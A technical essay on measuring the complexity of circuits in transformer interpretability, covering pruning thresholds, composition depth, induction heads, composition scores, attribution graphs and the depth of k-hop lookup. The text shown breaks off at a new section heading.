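# Composition depth, functional roles and modularity as measures of circuit complexity

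## What is a circuit, and why is counting its parts not enough?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Its central object is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task, such as copying a word from earlier in a text or choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The nodes are components of the network, and the edges are connections along which one component affects another.

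People can study a circuit in ways they can't study a whole network with millions or billions of weights, but some circuits are still too tangled to follow. Researchers usually report a circuit's complexity as a component count, the number of its nodes or edges. Composition depth, functional roles and modularity are alternative measures that concern how those parts fit together.

### The parts of a transformer

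Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The model's components add their outputs to this stream, and later components read from it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector leaving a layer as the sum of the vector that entered it, the output of every attention head in the layer, and the output of the layer's MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since each output stays in the sum, a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 directly, and every component has a possible edge to every component in later layers.

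Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. It weights each position by how well the key matches the query, then adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. An earlier component can affect a head through its queries, keys or values.

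MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately. Each block has a layer of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in explanations. Researchers therefore train a second model to re-express the activity as learned features. Only a few features are active at once, and they more often have one recognisable meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to replace all the MLP blocks of a language model. They use it to build attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the next.

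### Finding a circuit by pruning

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by fixing its output at an average value, to see what depends on it. A common variant, activation patching, takes three runs of the model, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The first run uses a normal prompt, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs. The third repeats the normal prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model then answers incorrectly, it was relying on that component.

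Automated methods apply this idea to every edge in the graph. ACDC patches one edge at a time and deletes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effects of all edges from gradients and keeping the edges with the highest scores. Edge Pruning gives every edge an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to learn which switches to leave on, with an objective that favors leaving few on. In all three methods, the size of the circuit depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

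Researchers want a circuit to be small as well as faithful, meaning that it behaves as the full model does. MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, gives better scores to circuits that keep high task performance with as few components as possible, and work on weight-sparse models (networks with most weights fixed at zero) also reports results as numbers of edges. Preferring small circuits is reasonable up to a point. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats the smallest circuit that suffices for a behaviour as its shortest description, and a short description should be easier to read than a long one. The parts of any graph are also easy to count.

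### What the count depends on

The number of parts in a circuit depends on what counts as one part. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows the nodes of a circuit to be whole attention or MLP blocks, or single features. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, an attention head is one node in the usual graph, or 64 if each channel of its output counts separately. An MLP block is one node, or 3,072 if each neuron counts separately. Counting learned features is ambiguous too. Ameisen and colleagues describe three features that are all active on the word "Digital" and differ only in the spellings and contexts they respond to. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they could fairly count as three nodes or as one.

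Changing the unit also changes the circuit's properties. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, and ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks as much as that task. The neuron circuits did much more damage to their own task than to any other when ablated, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A count of 30 components and a count of 3,000 neurons therefore measure different quantities.

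Edge counts can also mislead because of how circuits are tested. Makou and colleagues point out that when most studies check whether a circuit works, they keep every outgoing edge of a selected node, including edges that the search had discarded. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. A paper can therefore report a small number of edges alongside a score measured on a much larger graph.

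Even with the unit fixed, the count moves with the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues prune by influence. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the edges entering each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix A. The total strength of all paths between any two nodes is then B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a set share of the total, by default 0.8. They published the graph for one acronym prompt at four settings:

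| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as unexplained. All four rows describe the same model on the same prompt, yet the largest node count is almost nine times the smallest. The table shows no obvious point at which to stop pruning, because the loss per node rises steadily. Going from 236 nodes to 137 loses about 0.0004 of completeness per node removed, the next step about 0.0016 and the last about 0.0043. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary", a compromise between keeping the important paths and having a graph that a person can look at. These are only four points from one prompt, but they are enough to show that a node count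 is close to meaningless without a completeness score.

Even if researchers agree on a unit and a level of faithfulness, finding the smallest circuit that qualifies is computationally hard. Adolfi and colleagues study this problem for MLPs. Given a network, an input and a limit u, the task is to return a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input, if one exists. They prove that this is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. These are worst-case results for MLPs, and a particular trained network could be easier.

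Practical methods may not find the smallest circuit. A circuit is minimal if no smaller subset of its neurons would also do the job, and it has minimum size if no other circuit in the network that does the job is smaller. A 40-neuron circuit can be minimal even if a different circuit in the same network does the job with 12. Pruning in small steps can stop at the 40-neuron circuit, or at a larger one that is not yet minimal. Published sizes are therefore often upper bounds, and a large number may reflect a poor search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this with algorithms that provably reach several grades of minimality, which it tests on vision networks from the formal verification literature.

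Different circuits can also fit the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check completely. They enumerated its subgraphs and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. They argue that sparsity is not enough to choose between circuits, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that networks with wider hidden layers have significantly more equivalent circuits, and that training methods which encourage sparsity correlate only weakly with uniqueness.

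This happens in GPT-2 as well as in toy networks. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits on the indirect-object task, in which the model must finish a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of their union. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit for the task with three edges. The test is fairly lenient, since a circuit only has to score the right name above the wrong one, and guessing would succeed half the time. Still, the edge count for this behaviour in GPT-2 could be three or over a thousand, depending on which circuit is counted.

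Makou and colleagues present what may be the strongest case against measuring complexity by counting parts, because circuit size varied systematically while the computation apparently did not. They had five Pythia models (a family of open language models) copy sequences of tokens, varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits. Rarer tokens gave larger circuits. But the edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in every model above the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed an advantage of a percentage point or two, though they did detect a difference in small transformers built to use two separate rules.

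### Measuring difficulty for a reader

The natural test of a complexity measure is how well it predicts comprehension difficulty, meaning the time a person needs to understand a circuit and the errors they make when predicting what it does. To measure this difficulty, an experimenter could give someone a labelled circuit, time how long they study it, and then ask them for its output on new inputs or after a given node is ablated.

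In research on explainable AI, the prediction half of this is called forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used it to test heatmap explanations of a time-series classifier. A participant in that study could predict well without understanding the rule, for instance by learning that a certain highlighted shape goes with a certain class. Questions about ablations should partly guard against this, because they cover cases the reader has not seen.

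Studies of how well people understand a circuit should record time and errors separately. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to work out the true causal dependencies behind a model's written reasoning. They spent a median of 44 seconds on a question and got 29% right, barely above chance, and the time they took had no significant relation to their accuracy. Reasoning texts are not circuits, but the result is a reason not to use speed alone as a sign of understanding.

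Each structural measure captures something that a count misses and that could plausibly affect this difficulty. Composition depth is the number of operations on the longest chain from input to output, so it distinguishes ten components that work in parallel from ten that each need the one before. Average path length is a related, weighted measure. The number of functional roles is the number of distinct jobs in the circuit, so eight heads that all copy a name to the output are one thing to learn. Modularity is high when most of the edge weight falls within groups of nodes, and more than expected by chance. A reader might then be able to study the circuit one group at a time.

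### Instability in discovery

All of these scores describe a circuit found by a search, and repeated searches can find different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled a dataset 100 times and reran the whole search on each version. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits from these runs shared, on average, 56% of the edges that appeared in either. With fresh or paraphrased prompts, the figure was about 80%. The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, six of the seven configurations they tried on one Llama model had nearly equal error rates, 0.19 or 0.20, but returned circuits ranging in size from 10 to 28.

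The damage may differ between measures. Depth is a maximum over paths, so one edge falling below the threshold can shorten it, and one stray edge can lengthen it. A count of roles might be more stable if the circuits from different runs use different heads for the same jobs. This is a guess, but the interchangeable circuits that Makou and colleagues found are at least compatible with it.

Averaging over examples can also make these measures misleading. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that the standard procedure averages edge scores over all examples of a task and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model handles the examples in the same way. If it handles half of them by one route and half by another, the result is a merged graph whose depth or modularity may belong to neither route. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes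 a search that guarantees the circuit stays stable under changes to the example set. For circuit structure in general, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the result varies. Without a stability guarantee, researchers should do the same for depth and modularity, since a depth of 5 means little if another resample gives 8.

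## How is the depth of composition measured?

To measure composition depth, researchers establish which components use the outputs of others, then find the longest chain of these connections from input to output. The standard small example is the induction circuit, in which one attention head uses another's output.

### The induction circuit

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", a language model will usually predict "Sally" next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks makes this kind of prediction.

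In the first layer, a previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the position just before the current one. At "Sally", it copies information about "Aunt" into the residual stream, so the vector there represents both words. In the second layer, an induction head computes a query at the second "Aunt" and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. Those keys include what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is "Sally", the position whose predecessor was "Aunt". The induction head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises that word's score as the next word.

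Elhage and colleagues checked this account on random token sequences, each repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

The induction head can't compute its keys until the previous-token head has finished, so the two heads must run in sequence. The longest chain runs from the input through the previous-token head and the induction head to the output. Its depth is 2 if we count heads and 3 if we count edges. A model with a single attention layer can't contain this chain. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, heads copied earlier words to places where general statistics made them plausible, without using what had followed the current word when it last appeared.

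Elhage and colleagues distinguish three types of composition by which of the later head's inputs the earlier head changes. In query composition (Q-composition) it changes the queries, and in key composition (K-composition) it changes the keys. Both types affect which positions the later head copies from. In value composition (V-composition) the earlier head changes what the later head copies. The induction circuit uses K-composition, because the previous-token head changes the induction head's keys.

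Value composition is simpler than key or query composition. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 7 and another moves it on to position 12, the pair does what a single head could do by moving it directly from 3 to 12. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its effect on the vector it moves is the product of their weight matrices. Key and query composition don't reduce to a single head like this. A reader could therefore summarize a long chain of value composition as one movement of information, while an equally long chain through keys and queries may need an explanation for every step.

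Different algorithms can also have the same depth. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second induction mechanism, which uses query composition. An earlier head finds where the current token previously occurred and passes on that position. The induction head uses the position in its query, which it matches against the positions of past tokens. This circuit is also two heads deep.

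### Scoring connections from the weights

Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score to estimate how strongly one head can affect another. Let W be the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which the later one reads from it. The score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a pair of heads, W is the earlier head's output-value matrix, which combines the value step with the step that writes the result back to the stream. R depends on the type of composition. For K-composition it is the later head's query-key matrix, which turns a pair of vectors into an attention score. For Q-composition it is the transpose of that matrix, and for V-composition it is the later head's own output-value matrix. If the earlier head writes only in directions that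 the later head ignores, RW is zero and so is the score.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended the score to neurons and embeddings and proved several of its properties. The squared score is a weighted average:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. The score lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if each component uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

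Most scores are much lower than that, so we need a baseline to interpret them. Wang proved that if we rotate one component's directions at random, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. Averaged over all rotations, the writer's weight spreads evenly over the d directions of the stream, so the reader picks up 1/d of it whichever directions it uses. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, which gives an expected C² of 0.0013 and a typical C of about 0.036. A score of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, nearly eight times the chance level.

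Two of Wang's results suggest that the score measures something real. In randomly initialized models, only 2–3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and a similar share scored that far below it. For each of the five induction heads in the trained GPT-2 small, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score was the same previous-token head in layer 4. Wang computed this from the weights, without choosing a behaviour in advance. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) provides some further evidence by tracking the scores in a two-layer model during training. In the later stages, K-composition scores fell between the induction heads and the first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads.

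However, scoring above chance is too weak a test for an edge. In trained GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs, averaged over the three types of composition, scored at least two standard deviations above chance. If every such pair had an edge, the graph would be so dense that its longest chain would probably pass through most of the layers. Wang therefore uses a stricter test for his graph of the model's heads, comparing each pair with others of the same composition type and the same separation in layers.

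The score can also miss a narrow connection. Suppose two heads each spread their weight equally over 64 directions, share exactly one of those directions, and are otherwise orthogonal. By Wang's formula, C² is 1/64 × 1/64, or about 0.0002. That is well below the chance level, although the shared direction could carry a clear signal. Real heads seem to communicate through such narrow connections. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined known pairs of heads in GPT-2 and found that signals for query and value composition lay in subspaces of one or two dimensions, though it found no such signal for key composition. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes an alternative measure that compares the heads' subspaces directly. According to Wang, this measure ignores how strongly a head uses each direction.

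Because the score is calculated from weights alone, even a high score shows only that two components could communicate, not that they do so on a given input. Estimates for a chain are less certain than those for a single edge, because layer normalization rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input, adding an uncertain factor at every step. Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out which connections it relies on. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), for example, used the three types of composition to plan targeted ablations in a two-layer model.

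A software error in the original work shows how much the graph depends on the exact score. The library that Elhage and colleagues used reordered the matrices in a product, which is valid for traces and eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The resulting score was high for the match an induction head needs and filtered out other kinds of composition. Their published diagram therefore showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction added edges but left the longest chain at two heads, the maximum for a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

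### Finding the longest chain

The longest chain in a known circuit is easy to find, although finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is computationally hard. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier components to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one could feed the other and, counted the same way, 380,160 chains of three heads, but the longest chain can be found without listing every possible chain.

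The method is to go through the nodes in the order in which the model computes them. The input gets a depth of 0, and every other node v gets

depth(v) = 1 + the largest depth(u) among the nodes u with an edge to v

We already know the depth of everything that feeds a node when we reach it, so one pass that examines each edge once is enough. The output's depth is the number of edges on the longest path to it. If we also record which predecessor u gave the largest value at each node, we can follow those records back from the output to recover that path.

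In the induction circuit, the previous-token head has a depth of 1. The induction head has edges from the input, at depth 0, and from the previous-token head, at depth 1, so its depth is 2. The output has a depth of 3.

Attribution graphs contain error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activity that the learned features fail to reproduce. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A chain that starts at an error node doesn't start at the input, so it shouldn't count towards the depth. Giving error nodes a depth of minus infinity instead of 0 excludes these chains.

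Graphs that pool all token positions can contain false chains. Suppose head A affects what head B writes at one position, and head C reads only what B writes at a different position. The pooled graph contains the chain A → B → C, but no information travels along it. Attribution graphs avoid this by using a separate node for each feature at each position.

Layer number is not a reliable measure of depth. Deeper components do sit in later layers, but the residual stream lets a component skip any number of layers. *Talking Heads* gives an example from GPT-2, whose layers are numbered from 0. A head in layer 3 that detects repeated names feeds the values of an inhibition head in layer 7. The inhibition head feeds the queries of a head in layer 9 that copies a name to the output. This last head is in the model's tenth layer but is only third in the chain. A head in the final layer that used only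 the original token vectors would have a depth of 1.

The number of layers limits depth. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contributes at most one attention head and one MLP block to a chain, so no chain can have more than 24 components. The unpruned graph contains every possible edge, so its longest chain reaches this limit. Depth is therefore informative only after pruning, and even then a weak edge that survives can increase it.

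### Weighting paths by influence

Ameisen and colleagues measure depth by average path length, which gives weak paths little weight. They start from the normalized matrix A used in their pruning method. Its entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes directly from s.

The entry of Aᵏ for t and s is the total strength of all k-edge paths from s to t. For A², we multiply each intermediate node's share of t's input by s's share of that node's input, and add up the products. The average path length is the mean of k, weighted by the influence that reaches the output from the input tokens through k-edge paths.

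A small graph shows how this differs from the longest path. Suppose half of the influence on the output comes directly from the input, and the other half comes through a chain of two intermediate nodes, each of which gets all its input from the node before it.

| Path length in edges | Share of influence | Length × share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 |

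If a direct edge and a three-edge chain each supply half the influence, the longest path is 3 and the average is 2, although no path in the graph has two edges. If the chain supplies only 1% of the influence, the average falls to 1.02, while the longest path stays at 3 until a pruning threshold removes the chain, then drops to 1. The average is more stable, but it can hide a chain that contributes little on most prompts and is still necessary for understanding the remaining prompts.

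The average has two biases of its own. One comes from taking the absolute values of the edge weights. If two paths have large effects that cancel out, both still count as influential.

The other bias comes from the error nodes. They supply part of the input to other nodes, so a path loses some influence at every node it passes through, and long paths lose the most. Suppose error nodes supply 20% of the input to each intermediate node in the toy graph. The direct path still has a strength of 0.5, but the chain's strength falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average over the influence that still traces back to the input is now about 1.8, so the graph appears shallower only because the features explain less of it.

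This loss can be large. Ameisen and colleagues define a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. In their example graphs for one prompt, the score was 0.61 with one kind of feature and 0.37 with another. An average path length for the second graph would describe little more than a third of the influence on the output.

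### Shorter graphs from cross-layer features

Features from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also produce paths of different lengths. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to replace the MLP blocks. A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP block of a single layer, so its features read from that layer and write to it. The features of a cross-layer transcoder also read from one layer, but they can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

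Ameisen and colleagues built two attribution graphs for a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average path length was 3.7 in the graph with per-layer features and 2.3 in the graph with cross-layer features. They also compared the distribution of influence by path length over a dataset of ordinary text. They consider the reduction in path length one of the most important advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

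Much of the difference comes from repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, these all collapsed into layer 1 features, because a single cross-layer feature can supply the same information to every later layer.

The shorter graph is easier to work with because a researcher doesn't have to examine a series of near-identical features and decide that they belong together. A shorter chain is also less likely to have a gap. If a per-layer transcoder lacks a feature for one step of a long chain, the researcher can't trace the chain back to the input.

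The cross-layer graph is easy to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may misstate the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a feature for Denmark, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the model contains such a chain, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the model.

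Their intervention experiments give some idea of how far to trust the graphs. They changed feature activations and compared the effects in the model that the graph describes with those in the original model. One layer later, the two sets of effects were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for effects that travel through many layers, which matter most for measuring depth.

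The cross-layer graph is probably the better choice for a researcher who wants a first account of what happened on a prompt, but its average path length doesn't measure the model's own depth. With the same model and prompt, switching from per-layer to cross-layer features lowered the average from 3.7 to 2.3. The per-layer figure isn't the true depth either, because per-layer transcoders also make errors. Comparing the path lengths of two circuits is meaningful only if both graphs use the same kind of features.

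### Steps hidden by frozen attention

Both kinds of attribution graph leave out part of the computation. To make features' effects on one another linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze each head's attention pattern at the values it had on the prompt. The edges then show what information the heads moved between positions, but not why the heads attended to those positions. The graph therefore includes composition through values but omits composition through queries and keys.

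This removes the first step of induction. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph had direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. The previous-token step should explain why the model copied from that position, but it acts through the keys, so it doesn't appear in the graph, and a circuit that depends on two steps in sequence looks like a direct link.

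The graph can miss more steps on harder tasks. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following the label "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The intervention experiments wouldn't reveal the missing steps either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

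An earlier method for measuring depth has the same limitation. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model once, saved its attention patterns, and reused them in several further runs. In the first, they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, leaving only the direct path from input to output. In the second, they added the outputs the heads had computed in the first, which allowed paths through one head. A third run allowed paths through two. The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next shows what the longer paths contribute.

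Paths through two heads contributed little, even though this is the kind of model in which Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which depend on a chain of two heads. The frozen patterns already contain the result of the K-composition, so the method can detect only chains of V-composition, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Wang's composition scores suggest that larger models may be similar. In all seven models he examined, more head pairs were significantly below the chance level for V-composition than above it. In GPT-2 small, 65% were below and 25% were above. If heads depend on one another mainly through queries and keys, freezing attention hides most of the depth that comes from heads.

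Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep these steps visible by working backwards from each component's contribution to the predicted token. At an attention head, their method divides the credit among the positions the head copied from. It then splits the credit equally among the head's query, key and value, and passes each third to the earlier components that built it. It labels every step in a path with the branch it took.

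They tested the method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had established a circuit by intervening on individual connections. Over 100 prompts, they traced credit back from known heads and ranked the earlier heads that received it. Previous-token heads appeared among the sources of the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. The labels were also informative, since the inhibition heads always appeared among the sources of the name-copying heads' queries, with a median rank of 1, but among the sources of their keys in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10.

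Average path lengths from this method would still need careful interpretation, because they depend partly on how the researcher weights the query, key and value paths. The model itself doesn't determine these weights. For example, in an idealized induction circuit, the induction head's query and value come straight from the input, and its key comes entirely from the previous-token head. The query and value paths each have two edges, and the key path has three. The average path length is about 2.33 with equal weights, 2.5 if the key path gets half the weight, and 2 if attention is frozen, which leaves only the value path. The longest path has three edges under any weighting that includes the key path.

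Credit is also different from causal effect. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that components in layer 0 received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those without the task. They compared these components to a bias term, which adds the same amount regardless of the input. An average path length would include the steps through layer 0 even if they were unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Ameisen and colleagues chose average path length as a measure of graph complexity because a shorter path gives the reader fewer links to interpret. They present this as an intuition and didn't test whether people understood the shorter graphs faster or with fewer errors. Their examples give some reason to doubt it. The Copenhagen path has seven steps, but a reader can understand it as one idea that persists through the layers. The "Sally" graph has very short paths, and a reader could use it to explain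 where the word came from, but couldn't tell from it that changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" should make the model less likely to say "Sally".

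## How much depth does a task need, and is a shallower circuit simpler?

A circuit's depth is hard to interpret unless we know how much depth its task requires. Researchers can work out the required depth for artificial tasks with known algorithms. One such task requires repeating the search that an induction circuit performs. The shallowest known solution to this task is arguably harder to follow than a much deeper one.

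### Looking something up k times

In k-hop lookup, a model makes k induction searches in a row, and the answer to each search is the key for the next. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, give the example "baebcabebdea". The text ends in "a", and the letter after the previous "a" is "b", so the 1-hop answer is "b". The second hop starts from that "b" and finds the nearest "b" before it, which is followed by "c", so the 2-hop answer is "c".

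Let Xᵢ be the token at position i. A hop from i leads to the largest position j ≤ i for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ. The k-hop answer is the token we reach after k hops.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so doubling the number of hops adds only one layer. This holds even though we can't start a search until we know what to search for, which seems to require k steps in sequence. Each layer needs just one attention head, and the residual stream vector can stay the same length however large k is. The proof assumes the MLPs can compute any function, so it only restricts how information moves between positions.

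They also proved that the depth can't grow more slowly than log k, under three conditions:

- **An unproved conjecture about parallel computing has to hold.** It concerns groups of machines that each have much less memory than the input takes up. According to the conjecture, they need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Such machines can simulate a transformer using a number of rounds proportional to its layers, so a much shallower transformer would contradict the conjecture.
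- **The model has to be narrow.** The number of heads times the length of the vectors must grow more slowly than k. A wide enough model could gather the whole text into one vector and compute the answer from that.
- **The number of hops has to grow with the text.** The proof takes k to be a power of the text's length, at most its square root.

This lower bound describes how depth grows, so it doesn't prove that 16 hops need exactly six layers.

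### Sixteen hops by hand

Suppose the text is "abcabcabc…" and we want the 16-hop answer at position 40. That position holds an "a", and the previous "a" is at 37, so the first hop leads to the "b" at 38. Every hop goes back two positions, so sixteen hops go back 32, to the "b" at position 8.

The obvious method is to make the hops one at a time, from 40 to 38 to 36 and so on down to 8, which takes 16 hops. In a transformer, a previous-token head has to run first, as in the induction circuit, so the longest chain has 17 heads.

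The construction by Sanford and colleagues uses repeated doubling instead. After layer 2, every position stores a pointer to the position one hop back. In layer 3, the head at position 40 follows its pointer to position 38 and copies the pointer stored there, which leads to position 36. All the other positions do the same, so every pointer now covers two hops. Each later layer doubles the distance again.

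| Layer | Position 40 attends to | What it copies | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | the previous token | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | the position number 38 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | a pointer to 36 | 2 |
| 4 | 36 | a pointer to 32 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | a pointer to 24 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | a pointer to 8 | 16 |

This chain has six heads instead of 17, so the doubling circuit is also smaller if each head counts as one node. But if each position has its own node, as in an attribution graph, the two circuits are the same size, because both use 16 one-hop pointers and 15 further steps to combine them. The sequential circuit combines them one after another. The doubling circuit combines them in pairs, with 8 steps in layer 3, then 4, 2 and 1 in the next three layers. Depth captures this difference, which a count of position-specific nodes would miss.

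However, the shallower circuit is probably harder to understand. Someone who understands one hop of the sequential circuit understands all of them, and can check any hop with a single search of the text. In the doubling circuit, a pointer such as "the position eight hops back" has no obvious meaning in the text, and checking it takes eight searches unless we trust the pointers from the previous layer.

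The effects of ablation are also harder to predict in the doubling circuit. In the sequential circuit, the one-hop pointer at position 28 matters because 28 is on the path from 40 to 8. In the doubling circuit, removing the head's output at position 28 in layer 3 breaks the answer at position 40, but removing it in layer 4 makes no difference. To predict this, a reader has to work out which positions' pointers each layer uses.

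A shallower circuit can be more complicated. Thirteen hops need five layers, one fewer than 16 hops need. But 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, so the 13-hop circuit, unlike the 16-hop one, has to keep a second pointer at each position for the running total. That pointer covers 1, 1, 5 and finally 13 hops.

One reply is that depth may still be a fair guide to simplicity among circuits that run the same kind of algorithm. A doubling circuit for 4 hops has four layers, and the one for 16 hops adds two more intermediate quantities to learn. This seems right, but it's less convincing for the sequential method, where 16 hops take longer to trace than 4 but involve no new idea. I expect depth to predict the time a reader spends tracing better than the errors they make, though only an experiment with readers could show this. The reply is also hard to apply in practice, because a researcher must already understand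 a good deal about two circuits to know that they run the same kind of algorithm.

Giving long paths extra weight wouldn't solve the problem. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) proposes a complexity measure that sums cˡ over an input's paths to the output, where l is a path's length and c limits how much each step can amplify a change. If c is greater than 1, this measure heavily penalizes the sequential circuit for its long chain.

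### What small transformers learn

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops. The texts had 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. The six-layer model did well on every task, the five-layer model on tasks of up to 8 hops, and the four-layer model on tasks of up to 4. The three-layer model had an error rate below 1% on 1 and 2 hops, but its error rose rapidly beyond 2 hops, even though the construction can handle 3 hops in three layers.

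The trained models also seem to work much like the construction. In the construction, the heads in layers 2 to 6 attend to positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back. On one 16-hop example, Sanford and colleagues found heads in the six-layer model that attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. The match is close but not perfect, and one head in the last layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back depending on the task. On 16 hops, the four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong, and none of its heads after layer 2 closely matched a step of the algorithm.

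These models were wider than those the lower bound covers, with vectors of length 128 for texts of 100 tokens. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer. So the depth a task needs depends on the model's width as well as the task.

### Programs with a known depth

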